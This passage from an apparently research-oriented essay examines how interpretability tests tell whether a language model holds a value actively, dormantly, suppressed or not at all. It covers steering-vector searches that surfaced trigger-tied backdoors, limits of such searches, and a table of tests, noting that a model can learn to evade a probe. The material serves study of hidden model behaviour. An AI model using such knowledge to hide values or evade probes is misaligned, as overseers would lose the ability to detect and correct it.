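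When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text during training, the agents' average grades no longer rose above the level for naming the general subject. The models still learned the false facts, though one of the three learned them clearly less well and the other two showed smaller losses. Broad training as a chat assistant left little or no trace. A failed search would therefore be very weak evidence that a model had not acquired a value from ordinary training. The method also needs activations from both the original and the fine-tuned model. It works best on a preference that the model represents even when reading unrelated text, which is not true of a dormant value.

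### Searching without naming the value

A researcher who has no earlier copy of a model, and no particular value in mind, can search for any direction with a large effect. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) introduced a search method that adds a vector of fixed length at an early layer and adjusts it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. Random vectors of the same length usually do little more than make the model rephrase its answer, so a vector with an unusually large effect probably lies along a direction that the later layers use.

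Each search ends at a local optimum, a vector that no small adjustment would improve, and different random starting points can lead to different vectors. Many of these vectors have no interesting effect. But a search on a single arithmetic problem found one that made a small Qwen base model work through similar problems step by step, which raised its accuracy from 11 to 63 percent.

The most relevant test used models with a backdoor, a behaviour that training has tied to a particular trigger in the prompt. The search found backdoors in simple arithmetic using one prompt that lacked the trigger, so the behaviours were known to be dormant on that prompt. The search failed to find subtler backdoors.

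If such a search finds nothing resembling a given value, the strength of that evidence depends on the chance that each starting point leads to the value. If the chance is 1 percent, 100 independent starts would all miss the value 37 percent of the time. Nobody knows the chance for a value in a real model, and it could be zero if the prompt is unsuitable. For example, benevolence may have a large effect on the later layers when the prompt describes a colleague who has lost out, but hardly any when the prompt is an arithmetic problem.

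Eliciting a behavior by steering doesn't by itself show that the behavior was dormant in the model, since steering can produce states that no prompt produces. The backdoors are convincing examples of dormant behavior only because the researchers already knew the trigger.

### What each test should show

The table shows the result each test should ideally give when the direction represents the value. In practice, a dictionary entry can miss a feature, a model can learn to evade a probe, and a linear readout can miss a signal as faint as B's, so a low reading is always less certain than the table suggests. Only one row distinguishes a dormant value from an absent one, and only if the search finds an input that activates the value.

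| Test | Active | Dormant | Suppressed | Absent | States that look alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the direction on the test inputs | High | Low | High | Low | Active and suppressed; dormant and absent |
| Remove the direction on the test inputs | Answer changes | No change | No change | No change | Dormant, suppressed and absent |
| Add the direction | Answer usually changes | Answer often changes | Answer may change, depending on what cut off the effect | Answer may change | Potentially all four |
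| Search other ordinary inputs | More high readings that affect answers | High reading that affects the answer, if the search reaches a trigger | High readings without the former effect | Low readings only | Dormant and absent, if the search misses every trigger |
| Restore the readout from an earlier copy | Little change | No change on the test inputs | Effect returns, but only on relevant inputs | No change | Active, dormant and absent |
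| Train on a few examples of the value | Little left to learn | Often fast | Often fast | Sometimes fast | Dormant, suppressed and absent |
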